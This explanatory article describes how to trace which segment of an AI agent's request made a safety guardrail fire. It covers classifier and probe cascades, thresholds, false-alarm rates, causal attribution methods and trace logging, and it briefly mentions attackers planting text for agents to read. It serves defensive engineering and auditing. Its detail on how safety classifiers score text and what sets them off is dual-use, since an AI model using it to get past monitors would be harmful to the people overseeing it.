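# Tracing which input caused a guardrail to fire in an AI agent

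## What happens when a guardrail fires on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file reader or a web search, and reading the results until it has an answer. Companies that offer agents add guardrails, which are checks separate from the model's own judgement that can block, change or reroute an input, output or action. Many guardrails are classifiers, which score text for some category of harm, such as help with cyberattacks, and fire when the score reaches a threshold. The user then sees a refusal, an answer that breaks off, or a fallback answer from a different, usually less capable model.

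Users often can't see why a guardrail fired. The classifier may have scored many thousands of words, of which the user wrote one sentence. Anyone looking for the trigger, meaning the piece or pieces of text that made the guardrail fire, has to start with what the model received.

### What one request contains

A request is everything an application sends to the model in one call. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, shows a session where a programmer asks for a fix to a login bug. The page gives sizes in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anthropic describes the counts as representative, so a real session will differ. After the agent has read the relevant files, its request looks like this.

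| Segment | Tokens | Who wrote it | What the user's screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (core instructions) | 4,200 | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Memory file | 680 | The model, in earlier sessions | Nothing |
| Details of the computer and folder | 280 | The application | Nothing |
| Names of available tools | 120 | Developers of the connected tools | Nothing |
| Descriptions of optional skills | 450 | Authors of the skills | Nothing |
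| The user's standing preferences | 320 | The user, at some earlier date | Nothing |
| Project instructions | 1,800 | The project team | Nothing |
| The typed message | 45 | The user | All of it |
| Four source files | 6,900 | The project's programmers | A one-line notice for each |
| Two rule files that load with them | 670 | The project team | A one-line notice for each |
| Results of a text search | 600 | The project's programmers | A one-line notice |

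Each row is a segment, a piece of the request with one origin. The rows above the typed message form the preamble, the 7,850 tokens that the application sends before anything the user types. The typed message is about 0.3% of the 16,065-token total. The tool row is small only because Claude Code by default lists the tools' names and fetches the full descriptions when a task needs them. If a developer switches that off, every description loads at the start.

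The agent in this session doesn't fetch any web pages. If it did, a page's text would enter the request as the result of a tool call, just as a file's text does, and it might have been written by someone whom nobody involved knows.

Conversation history makes it hard to pick out the text the user typed. When the programmer sends a 40-token follow-up, the application also sends the earlier exchange, which includes the model's analysis and edits, the output of a test run, and messages from a formatting script. The programmer typed 85 of the request's roughly 19,700 tokens. The follow-up also asks for a subagent, a helper that works from a separate request. The subagent receives a system prompt, the project instructions, the tool and skill listings, and a 120-token task description that the main model wrote. It reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. If a guardrail fires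 inside the subagent, the request that triggered it contains no message from the user.

OpenAI builds its coding agent, Codex, in a similar way. According to InfoQ (2026), the opening prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools, and an input that mixes the user's message with project files and details of the local machine. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Each result is another segment that a guardrail may score.

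### Where guardrails stand, and the main kinds

An input guardrail checks the request before the model answers. An output guardrail checks the answer as it streams and can stop it partway, when the user already has some of the text. An exchange guardrail checks the request and answer together. In an agent, a guardrail can also run after the model decides to call a tool but before the tool runs, when it can still stop a command from deleting a folder or sending an email. In Claude Code, developers can attach scripts called hooks to tool events. Anthropic warns that a hook that runs after a tool call can report an error but cannot block anything, since the tool has already run.

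Fixed rules are the simplest guardrails. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with fingerprints of known child abuse material. A match identifies the file responsible. Tracing the responsible input is harder with guardrails that learn from examples.

A language model can also act as the judge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put a detection instruction before the text, gave both to one of Google's Gemini models, and parsed the reply into a yes or a no, with no score. Running a second large model over all traffic is expensive, so companies also train smaller language models solely for classification. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's safety classifiers as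 smaller automated systems that detect when someone asks the main model, Claude Fable 5, for a restricted task or when the model produces a harmful output.

Probes need even less computation. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token it processes. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input, so it adds almost no computation to what the model already does. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a simple probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for one pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter model. But a probe's decision is harder to trace, because its score depends on how the main model represented the text. An outsider who has the full request but not the activations cannot recompute the score.

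Several guardrails usually run at once. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 for cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning). A cybersecurity flag can send the request to Opus 4.8, a biology or model-development flag sends it to Opus 5, and a distillation flag blocks it. A guardrail can also change the request. Anthropic mentions adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. The request then contains a segment that neither the user nor the application's developer wrote.

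### Constitutional classifiers as a worked case

Anthropic has published two generations of one guardrail design, which together show how the positions and kinds of guardrail combine. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The design starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model wrote sample prompts and answers to fit the categories, and the researchers varied these by translation and paraphrase and trained the classifiers on the result. The rules therefore affect the classifiers only through training. A running classifier doesn't consult the constitution, and its score doesn't identify which rule applied.

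The 2025 system used an input classifier to read the prompt and a separate output classifier to read only the answer. After each token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the stream once an estimate exceeded the threshold. The words that raised the estimate most may come well before the stopping point, so that point is weaker evidence for tracing than it seems.

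That division can miss an answer that looks harmless alone but harmful next to the prompt that produced it, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt by itself first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, always in the context of the prompt. A block before any output must therefore be based on the prompt alone, while a block partway through the answer can be based on the prompt, the answer, or the combination.

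The production version of 2026 works in two stages. A probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number and that a standard function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. As an invented example, if the probe gives 3 and the second classifier gives −1, their weighted combination might be 1.2, a probability of about 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail fires. It would not have fired on the second classifier's score alone, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27, so it would be wrong to report that "the classifier" flagged the text.

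Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, where it scored live requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalation in a hundred led to a flag. The weights above are from that version. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June 2026 that the company's current filters, rolled out earlier that year, follow the newer approach.

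The Google cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested instead uses a probe with two thresholds. Text that scores below the lower threshold passes, and text that scores above the upper one triggers the guardrail based on the probe's score alone. Text that scores in between goes to a prompted language model, which decides whether the guardrail fires. This matters for tracing because either the probe or the language model may have made the decision in a given firing.

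### Score, threshold and false alarm

Kramár and colleagues compute σ(f(X) + b), where X stands for the activations, f is the small trained function, b is a constant and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The probe fires if that number exceeds the threshold τ. Training sets f and b, but people choose τ. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also stops more harmless text. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen on chats is weak evidence of how often the same classifier will fire on an agent's request full of source code and search results.

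A false alarm occurs when a guardrail fires on material that its own policy allows. Published rates need careful reading. Sharma and colleagues reported that the 2025 classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Anthropic presents the newer system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from that figure. However, the comparison table in the 2026 paper gives 0.073% for the previous system, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.05% also covers all flagged queries, whether or not they were flagged correctly, so it is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

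Even at that low rate, an agent that made 300 calls per run, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, would trigger at least one flag in about 14% of runs. The calls are not independent, because each request repeats most of the previous one. Flags therefore probably cluster in a few runs where the same passage triggers the guardrail repeatedly, while many runs have none.

Some firings on harmless text are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company expects to be benign but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch it blocked almost all biology queries. A journalist at Understanding AI typed "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer by the time his article appeared.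 In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier, which in its own tests cut fallbacks on biology queries by about 85%.

Those cases are hard to call simple false alarms. The protein question was harmless, but the classifier was probably working as its makers intended. Explaining the block only as a classifier mistake would miss that someone chose what the classifier should block. Guardrails can also change within days, so a person who repeats a blocked request later may be testing a different one.

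### What the guardrail reads

A guardrail can only fire on text it receives, and guardrails differ in what they receive. The 2025 output classifier did not receive the prompt, and the probes in the Gemini study monitor inputs but not answers. Anthropic's current checks cover much more. They run on every user request and, according to the company's help page, review everything the model reads, including memory, content from connectors (links to outside services such as a document store), web search results and files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the same about Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Content that the user never typed can therefore cause a block or a fallback, even when the user types only "hello!"

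The help pages also warn that a user who switches back to the stronger model may fall back again if the original request is still in the conversation, and they suggest editing the previous message before retrying. This makes sense when the trigger is in that message, but editing it won't remove a trigger in a memory file or search result.

### Four questions for a trace

Suppose the text search in the login-bug session also returned a few lines from an old penetration-test report that a colleague had saved in the project folder. The report is a consultant's account of trying to break into the company's systems. The agent is running on Opus 5 when a guardrail fires and Opus 4.8 takes over, while the programmer's screen shows a request to fix a login bug. Explaining the event requires answering four questions from the trace, the linked record of the steps in the agent's run.

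The move to Opus 4.8 suggests that the guardrail that fired was the cybersecurity classifier, but this is an inference from the outcome. Providers differ in what their interfaces report about a refusal, and a category name doesn't identify which stage of a cascade made the decision.

The guardrail first fired on the request that included the search results. Earlier requests, sent at the start and after each file the agent read, had included the same message from the programmer and passed. Someone who looks only at that message sees no difference between the requests that passed and the one that failed.

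The search results are the obvious candidate for what made the guardrail fire because they were new. But they are 600 tokens long, so identifying them doesn't identify the passage responsible, and the lines from the report might have scored below the threshold without the surrounding code about login tokens.

The consultant wrote that passage, the colleague saved it, and the agent's own search pulled it into the request, all without the programmer's involvement. The right response depends on the passage's provenance, the record of where the text came from and what happened to it on the way. If an attacker had planted similar lines on a web page for the agent to find, the classifier might have given them the same score, but the guardrail would have caught an attack instead of raising a false alarm.

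## What does it mean to say that one input caused the decision?

In the login-bug session, the penetration-test report was among the newest text in the request when the guardrail fired, so it is a possible cause. "The report caused the firing" could mean that the report was enough by itself to make the classifier fire, or that the classifier would not have fired without it. A passage can meet either condition without meeting the other.

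Philosophers have long argued over these two ideas, both of which apply to guardrails. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts from a sentence in which David Hume defined a cause twice. The first definition is based on regularity. Later philosophers refined it by defining a cause as any member of a minimal set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. Under the second definition, the effect would not have happened without the cause, or in Hume's words, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Courts use a version of this second definition called the but-for test, as Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

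### Four definitions

Write N for all the segments in a request and S for any selection of them. Let f(S) be the classifier's score when it receives only S, and let τ be the threshold. The decision is then:

v(S) = 1 if f(S) ≥ τ, and v(S) = 0 otherwise

A flagged request has v(N) = 1, and attribution means explaining that 1 by pointing to segments.

Leave-one-out applies the but-for test to text. It deletes one segment, i, runs the classifier on the rest and subtracts the new decision from the original one, v(N) − v(N without i). A result of 1 means the classifier would not have fired without the segment.

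The single-segment test deletes everything except i and computes v({i}). A result of 1 means that the segment was enough by itself.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to work out what taking part in a cooperative game is worth to each player. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a form that is easier to calculate. Line the players up in a random order, let them join one at a time, and record how much each adds to the players already there. The value is the average over all orders:

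φ_i = E[v(P_i together with i) − v(P_i)]

Here P_i is the set of players that come before i, and E is the average. The players are segments, added one at a time to an empty request, and the segment that makes the classifier fire gets the credit for that order. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applies the value in the same way to votes, where a group of members either carries a motion or doesn't.

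A minimal firing set is a set M with v(M) = 1 and v = 0 for every proper subset, so M fires but no smaller part of it does. This is the refined version of Hume's regularity definition. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) bases an explanation method on nearly the same idea. The method searches an input for small sets of features whose score still reaches τ when everything else is masked. A minimal firing set need not be the smallest firing set. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) draws this distinction for explanations in general. If A fires alone while D and E fire only together, then {A} and {D, E} are both minimal, though {A} has fewer members.

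### Redundant and joint triggers

Two invented cases show how much these definitions can differ. In the redundant case, segments A and B are two copies of the penetration-test report, one in the search results and one in a memory file. In the joint case, A is the report and B is source code that handles login tokens. In both cases, segment C is a formatting rule that adds nothing to any score, the threshold is 0.5, and an empty request scores 0.

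| Segments that the classifier receives | Redundant case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, fires | 0.3, passes |
| B | 0.7, fires | 0.3, passes |
| C | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| A and B | 0.9, fires | 0.8, fires |
| A and C | 0.7, fires | 0.3, passes |
| B and C | 0.7, fires | 0.3, passes |
| A, B and C | 0.9, fires | 0.8, fires |

Each definition turns these scores into an answer:

| Definition | Redundant case | Joint case |
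|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No segment | A and B |
| Single-segment test | A and B | No segment |
| Shapley value of A, B, C | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Minimal firing sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |

Leave-one-out fails in the redundant case because whichever copy remains is enough to trigger the classifier. An investigator who deleted each segment in turn would see the guardrail fire every time and might conclude that the text did not cause it. The single-segment test fails in the joint case because the report and the code reach 0.5 only together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same weakness with a model's answer that Alice is taller than Charlie, which depends on one passage comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie.

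Redundancy isn't rare in real text. Carter and colleagues ran their method on a network that predicts how favourably a beer review rates the aroma. In one review, they found three separate groups of words, each enough for a positive prediction.

An investigator who can see scores as well as decisions has a little more information. In the redundant case, deleting either copy lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, so leave-one-out on scores assigns 0.2 each to A and B and 0 to C. In the joint case, it assigns 0.5 each to A and B. But many guardrails report only that they fired, and a language model that answers yes or no gives no score.

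### Why the Shapley value cannot separate the cases

A, B and C can arrive in six orders. In the redundant case, the classifier fires as soon as either copy arrives, so the credit goes to whichever of A and B comes first. In the joint case, it goes to whichever of the two comes later. A comes before B in three of the orders and after B in the other three, so each gets an average credit of 1/2 in both cases, and the averages can't be used to tell the cases apart.

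A better calculation wouldn't change the result, because it follows from the postulates Shapley uses to define the value, which are symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Symmetry gives equal shares to players with equal roles, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the total. Since A and B have equal roles and C never changes the outcome, A and B must each get half of the total of 1. Using scores instead of decisions changes their shares to 0.45 in the redundant case and 0.40 in the joint case, but these are still half of the totals, which are now 0.9 and 0.8.

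The Shapley value is more useful when segments have unequal roles. One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, the owner of the left glove gets about 0.667 and the other two owners get about 0.167 each. A request has the same structure if the classifier fires only when a report appears with at least one of two source files. The report would then have a much higher Shapley value than either file, which helps when there is time to inspect only one segment. The Shapley value ranks the segments but doesn't show which of them work together.

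### What to remove

Minimal firing sets do record this. To stop a guardrail from firing, a developer has to remove at least one segment from every minimal firing set. In the redundant case the sets are {A} and {B}, so the developer has to remove both copies of the report. In the joint case the only set is {A, B}, so the developer can remove whichever segment the task doesn't need. Here that is the report, because the agent needs the login code to fix the bug.

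Getting this wrong wastes time and can also lead the programmer to rule out a segment that was responsible. Suppose the memory file holds a second copy of the report. If the programmer deletes the report from the search results, tries again and gets the same block, they would naturally but wrongly conclude that the report was harmless.

The rule assumes that adding text never stops a classifier from firing, which may not be true of real classifiers. A line stating that the client had authorised the penetration test might lower the score, so deleting it could raise the score. Carter and colleagues observed that scores can dip below the threshold and recover as their method masks more of the input, so they don't stop searching at the first dip. Their procedure also guarantees only that removing any single feature from a set makes the score fall below τ. This is weaker than requiring that no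 proper subset fires, but the number of subsets to check grows quickly with the number of segments. The eleven segments of the login-bug request have 2,048 subsets, while leave-one-out needs eleven runs. Delta debugging, a search method from software testing, avoids checking most of those subsets.

Under Halpern's definition, the causes are the sets to remove rather than the firing sets. In his example, a forest fire has two possible sources, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either was enough, the cause is the pair and each source is only part of it, because both would have to change to prevent the fire. Likewise, segments A and B are separate causes in the joint case and a single combined cause in the redundant one. An earlier definition by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl counts each source as a cause in both versions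 of the fire, so, like the Shapley value, it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. For guardrails, which definition is useful depends on the job. A developer who wants the agent to resume needs to know what to remove. The team that maintains the classifier benefits more from knowing the minimal firing sets, because each is a pattern that could cause false alarms in other people's requests.

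The order of events matters when several guardrails run in sequence. Suppose an input guardrail blocks the request because of the report, and an output guardrail would have stopped the answer anyway. Deleting the report would not have got the programmer an answer, so under a simple but-for test the report was not a cause. Lewis and Halpern would both still count it as one, because the input guardrail is the one that acted. Halpern holds fixed the fact that the output guardrail did not fire, and then asks what deleting the report would change. In practice, this means testing whether the guardrail that fired would still have fired without the report, not whether the user would eventually have received an answer. A classifier that computes one score for the whole request has no such order of events, so the redundant case is symmetrical. Lewis declined to discuss symmetrical cases because he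 had no firm opinions about them.

### What deleting text does to the answer

To get a request without the report, an investigator could rerun the agent in a project folder that never contained it, or delete the report from the recorded request. A rerun may differ from the start, since the agent might open other files or word its searches differently. Lewis argues that when we imagine that an event didn't happen, we should normally leave history unchanged until just before the event. That favours deleting the report from the recorded request, which leaves the rest of the request unchanged.

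Cutting the request down can produce an input unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers on sample prompts and answers, and a search result with no search before it resembles neither. The score for such a fragment may reflect the missing context as much as the words. It could be too high, because the text that made the fragment harmless is missing, or too low, because the classifier learned to recognise harm from a whole conversation. So v({A}) = 1 shows that the classifier fires on A alone, but it is weaker evidence that A made it fire on the full request.

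This problem is worst for the single-segment test, which deletes all but 45 of 16,065 tokens to test the programmer's typed message by itself, whereas leave-one-out deletes only those 45. Tests based on deletion have another problem, though. Carter and colleagues object that a search for the smallest omission that changes a decision can turn up adversarial artefacts, which are odd cuts that change the output but give a person little to interpret.

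Replacing text can make the input more natural than deleting it. Carter and colleagues replaced each masked feature with its average value in the data. Replacements drawn at random changed the predictions about as much as averages did, while zeros, another common choice, changed them more. A developer who can send only text to a guardrail has no average to use and must choose a filler, such as a blank, a placeholder or a harmless passage of the same length. The choice of filler can affect the result, so it belongs in the test report.

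A more careful test varies the rest of the input many times. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls a set of features sufficient if, with high probability, the classification stays the same when the other features are given random values consistent with that set. To apply this to a guardrail, we could keep A, fill the rest of the request with twenty different harmless passages in turn, and count how often the classifier fires. Nineteen firings out of twenty would be much better evidence about A than a single firing on a fragment.

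It also makes sense to test the filler with no original segments present. If it still reaches the threshold, none of the definitions applies. Carter and colleagues' method returns no set in that case, which they describe as a sort of default decision. The investigator should then look at the threshold or the policy behind the classifier.

### One step or two

So far, we have asked which segment of the input made the classifier fire. That one step is enough for an input guardrail, which scores the request directly. An output guardrail that scores only the model's answer needs a two-step explanation. The first step identifies the passage in the answer that made the classifier fire, and the second identifies what in the request led the model to write that passage.

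The earlier definitions work for the step from answer to decision, with passages of the answer as the segments. The step from request to answer needs a different quantity, the probability that the model would write the recorded answer, Y, given only the segments in S. Generating a new answer for each S is less reliable, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Computing the probability requires access to the model. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an open model as a substitute when the original is out of reach. The result shows which segments would have led the substitute to the answer, which is only indirect evidence about the original.

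For Lewis, causes form chains, so if the answer depended on a segment and the firing depended on the answer, the segment was a cause of the firing. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, object that causation doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose the project instructions require every answer to end with a summary table, and the classifier fires on a paragraph about stealing login tokens. The recorded answer would have been very unlikely without those instructions, so they score highly as a cause of the answer, but they had nothing to do with the firing. The investigator should therefore find the passage that made the classifier fire first, and then trace only that passage.

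Anthropic's exchange classifier scores the answer in the context of the prompt, so the report may have raised the score directly, as part of the prompt, or indirectly, by leading the model to write something that raised it. To measure the direct effect, an investigator can delete the report from the classifier's input and keep the recorded answer. If the classifier still fires, the report may have acted through the answer, and the investigator needs to check whether the report changed what the model wrote.

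### Cause, intent and blame

Neither question is about anyone's intent. In the joint case, the login code is as much a cause as the report, even though nobody would call the code suspicious.

People nevertheless tend to single out one cause. Lewis says they may choose, for example, whatever is abnormal, whatever someone could have controlled, or whatever they consider good or bad, but he leaves these choices out of his analysis. They may be reasonable in an incident review, where the unusual presence of a penetration-test report deserves more attention than ordinary source code. But they are judgements about people and practices, and they need evidence about who put the text there and why, which a score cannot provide.

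The definitions also leave out some possible causes. They vary the segments but hold f and τ fixed, so they can assign responsibility only to text. Yet the joint case would have passed with a threshold of 0.85, so whoever chose 0.5 also made a difference. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is relative to a model, and that building the model includes deciding which factors to examine and which to treat as background. Anyone assessing blame for a false alarm should also consider the threshold and the classifier's training.

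### What attribution needs

To answer even the one-step question, an investigator needs four things:

- The exact text that the classifier scored. Even a small difference in wording may move a score across the threshold.
- The same classifier and threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, neither copy of the report in the redundant case would fire alone, though the two together still would. The redundant case would have become a joint one, and the advice about what to remove would change with it. If the guardrail has several stages, the investigator needs all of them.
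- The ability to run the classifier again on altered text. Every definition compares the original decision with decisions that the guardrail never made at the time. A record of one score cannot supply them. If the guardrail gives different results for the same text, each comparison needs several runs.
- The boundaries of the segments, with the origin of each. If both copies of the report were in one file and the investigator treated that file as a single segment, leave-one-out and the single-segment test would both identify it, and the redundancy would vanish from the results. Without the origins, an investigator may find the responsible words but not the file, tool or person they came from.

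For the two-step question, the investigator also needs the recorded answer and access to the model that wrote it. With a probe, the investigator needs that access even for the one-step question.

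## What must be logged to trace the decision afterwards?

Most of the details an investigator needs, such as the exact text scored and the version of the guardrail, are short-lived. The agent assembles a different request at each step, and the company that runs the guardrail may update the classifier. Unless software saves these details when the guardrail fires, the investigator can only guess which input caused it.

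### Traces, spans and parent links

Engineers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. One click on a shopping site can start work in dozens of programs on different machines, and when an order fails, someone has to find the program responsible. In distributed tracing, each program writes a record called a span for each step it performs. The span contains the step's start and end times and its attributes, which are named details such as the model used.

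Each span records its own ID, a trace ID shared by every span in the run, and a parent ID, which is the ID of the step that started this one. Only the first span in a run has no parent ID. Tracing software uses these IDs to arrange the spans in a tree, even if they arrive from several machines and out of order.

Suppose the programmer's agent has fixed the login bug and hands the testing to a subagent. The penetration-test report from the text search recommends checking that an account locks after repeated wrong passwords. The main model includes this check in the subagent's task description, and the subagent proposes a command that tries fifty wrong passwords on a test copy of the site. A guardrail scores the command and blocks it. The table lists the spans from this invented run, with small numbers in place of the long random strings that real systems use.

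| Span | Step | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main agent's run | None |
| 2 | The main model asks for a text search | 1 |
| 3 | The search tool returns results, including lines from the report | 1 |
| 4 | The main model writes the subagent's task description | 1 |
| 5 | The subagent's run | 1 |
| 6 | The subagent's model proposes the command | 5 |
| 7 | The call to the command tool | 5 |
| 8 | The guardrail scores the command and blocks it | 7 |

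The investigator starts at span 8 and moves up. Its parent, span 7, identifies the tool call that the guardrail stopped. Span 5 shows that the call came from the subagent, and span 1 is the run that the programmer started. These spans already explain why someone who asked for a login fix got a message about a blocked command.

But the path from span 8 to span 1 misses span 3, where the report entered the run. A parent link records which step started another, and the search didn't start the subagent. The report affected the command through text. The main model read the report in the search results and wrote the task description, and the subagent's model read that description and wrote the command. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* describes a graph view in Google's console that emphasises the causal relationships between spans. Those relationships are between operations and don't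 identify the text that made a classifier fire, so the log also has to record where each segment came from.

The tree stays connected only if every program passes on the identifiers. Within one program, the tracing library does this in memory. Between web services, the identifiers usually travel in traceparent, a header standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. It contains the trace ID and the caller's span ID. The receiving program writes its own spans under the same trace ID and uses the caller's span ID as their parent. A second header, tracestate, holds extra data for particular tracing products. According to Navigara, a site that summarises code changes, a September 2026 change to OpenAI's Codex drops oversized tracestate values from some outgoing messages but keeps traceparent, so the spans can still be linked.

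A subagent needs the identifiers too. The program that starts it should pass them in code, because a model might miscopy a long random string into a task description. A tool or subagent that doesn't receive the identifiers starts a new trace, and the investigator finds a blocked command with nothing linking it to the run that led to it. A shared conversation ID can help match the two traces, but it doesn't show which step started which.

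### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

Spans from different companies are easier to combine if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes such names in documents called semantic conventions. An OpenTelemetry group has been working on conventions for generative AI since April 2024, according to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software.

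OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an invoke_agent span for an agent's run, with attributes for the agent's version and the conversation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, whose spans are usually named "chat" followed by the model's name. OpenTelemetry also defines an execute_tool span for tool execution. In the run above, spans 1 and 5 would be invoke_agent spans, spans 2, 4 and 6 chat spans, and spans 3 and 7 execute_tool spans.

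OpenTelemetry requires a model-call span to include the type of operation and the provider, and recommends including the model that answered, the reason it stopped and the number of tokens. These attributes offer indirect clues. When a guardrail on Opus 5 switches a request to Opus 4.8, the span could list Opus 5 as the requested model and Opus 4.8 as the model that answered, if the interface reports the switch. A jump of about 600 input tokens from one call to the next would point to the text search.

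OpenTelemetry records input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions only if the developer opts in, so a trace made with the default settings lacks the text that the guardrail may have scored. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. But those definitions are part of the preamble, and one of them could have triggered the guardrail.

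Turning on content recording doesn't guarantee an exact copy either. OpenTelemetry allows tracing libraries to offer filters that shorten or remove messages. Its format also stores a conversation as structured data, with a role for each message and a type for each part, whereas a guardrail may score one long string that other software built from that data. The structure helps show where text came from, because a tool call and its result share an ID in OpenTelemetry's sample messages. An investigator could use such an ID to match the search results in span 4's input to the search that produced them.

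OpenTelemetry also defines events, which are time-stamped notes that a program can attach to a span. Evaluation events record judgements about a model's answer. An evaluation can happen long after the answer without blocking anything, so a bad score in such an event isn't evidence that a guardrail acted.

All these conventions are provisional. OpenTelemetry's pages on agents and model calls carried the label "Development" in April 2026, and its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* carries it as well. The label also applied to the model-call span, although OpenObserve describes the chat conventions as mature and only those for agents and tools as still in Development. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice now directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI, which had 123 open issues on 22 May 2026.

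OpenTelemetry asks existing tracing libraries to keep their older format until a developer opts in to the newest one. Two services in the same company may therefore record the same detail under different names, and a search of old logs for one name will miss some records.

### A span for the guardrail

The April 2026 conventions list eight standard operations, such as chat, execute_tool and retrieval, but no guardrail check, so span 8 in the run above would have no standard name. A draft proposal would add a span called apply_guardrail and an event for each finding, or problem the guardrail detects. Google and Microsoft both ship software that uses the apply_guardrail name.

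Microsoft specifies that a guardrail's span should be a child of the operation it protects, as span 8 is a child of span 7. If several guardrails check the same operation, each can have its own span under it, so an investigator can see which ones fired. The span records details of the whole check, and Microsoft allows it to hold several findings. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* defines the fields of a finding.

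| Field | Where it appears | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Span | What the guardrail checked, such as an input or an output |
| Decision | Span | What the guardrail decided |
| Guardian | Span | The guardrail that made the decision |
| Policy | Span | The policy behind the check |
| Risk category | Every finding | The kind of risk |
| Risk severity | Every finding | How serious the risk is |
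| Risk score | Finding, optional | A number for the risk |
| Risk metadata | Finding, optional | Further details, as a list of short texts |
| Policy ID, name and version | Finding, optional | The policy that triggered this finding |
| Policy decision type | Finding, optional | The decision for this finding alone |

Logging each finding separately helps when one request breaks several rules. If the log lists both a password attack and a leaked email address, a developer who fixes only one will know why the next attempt failed.

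The finding doesn't record everything needed for attribution. The score is optional, and there is no field for the threshold, so a risk score of 0.62 could be far above the threshold or just over it. There is also no field for the segment responsible. Developers could put segment names in the metadata, but each company would probably do this differently, so tracing software couldn't rely on it.

NVIDIA's toolkit for guardrails, NeMo Guardrails, records more about how a guardrail reached its decision. Its *span reference* describes a tree with a span for the request, spans for the actions that each guardrail runs, and a span for each language-model call within an action. The trace therefore shows whether a guardrail that is meant to consult a language model did so. The toolkit reconstructs the spans from its own log after the request finishes, so a crash partway through might leave the trace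 incomplete.

### Model Armor and AgentTrace

Google's Model Armor screens the text going into and coming out of a model. Its apply_guardrail span has only technical attributes, such as the project and the cloud region. The decisions are in two child spans, one for the request and one for the response. Each child span can record the decision type, a numeric code, a readable reason, the policy, and the filters that the content violated.

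A developer can use these log fields to tell whether the guardrail objected to the request or the response, and on what grounds. When the decision type is "modify", Model Armor removed sensitive data from the text. The model then received different text from what the guardrail checked, so a rerun needs the original text.

The attributes don't include a score, threshold or list of segments. The policy ID is the full name of a template, which stores the settings that Model Armor applies. The format of that name doesn't include a version, so if an administrator edits the template, spans from before and after the edit could have the same ID. When a request contains a type of content that Model Armor doesn't support, Model Armor writes a span with an error. Someone who only counted spans might conclude that the guardrail had checked and passed text that it never scored.

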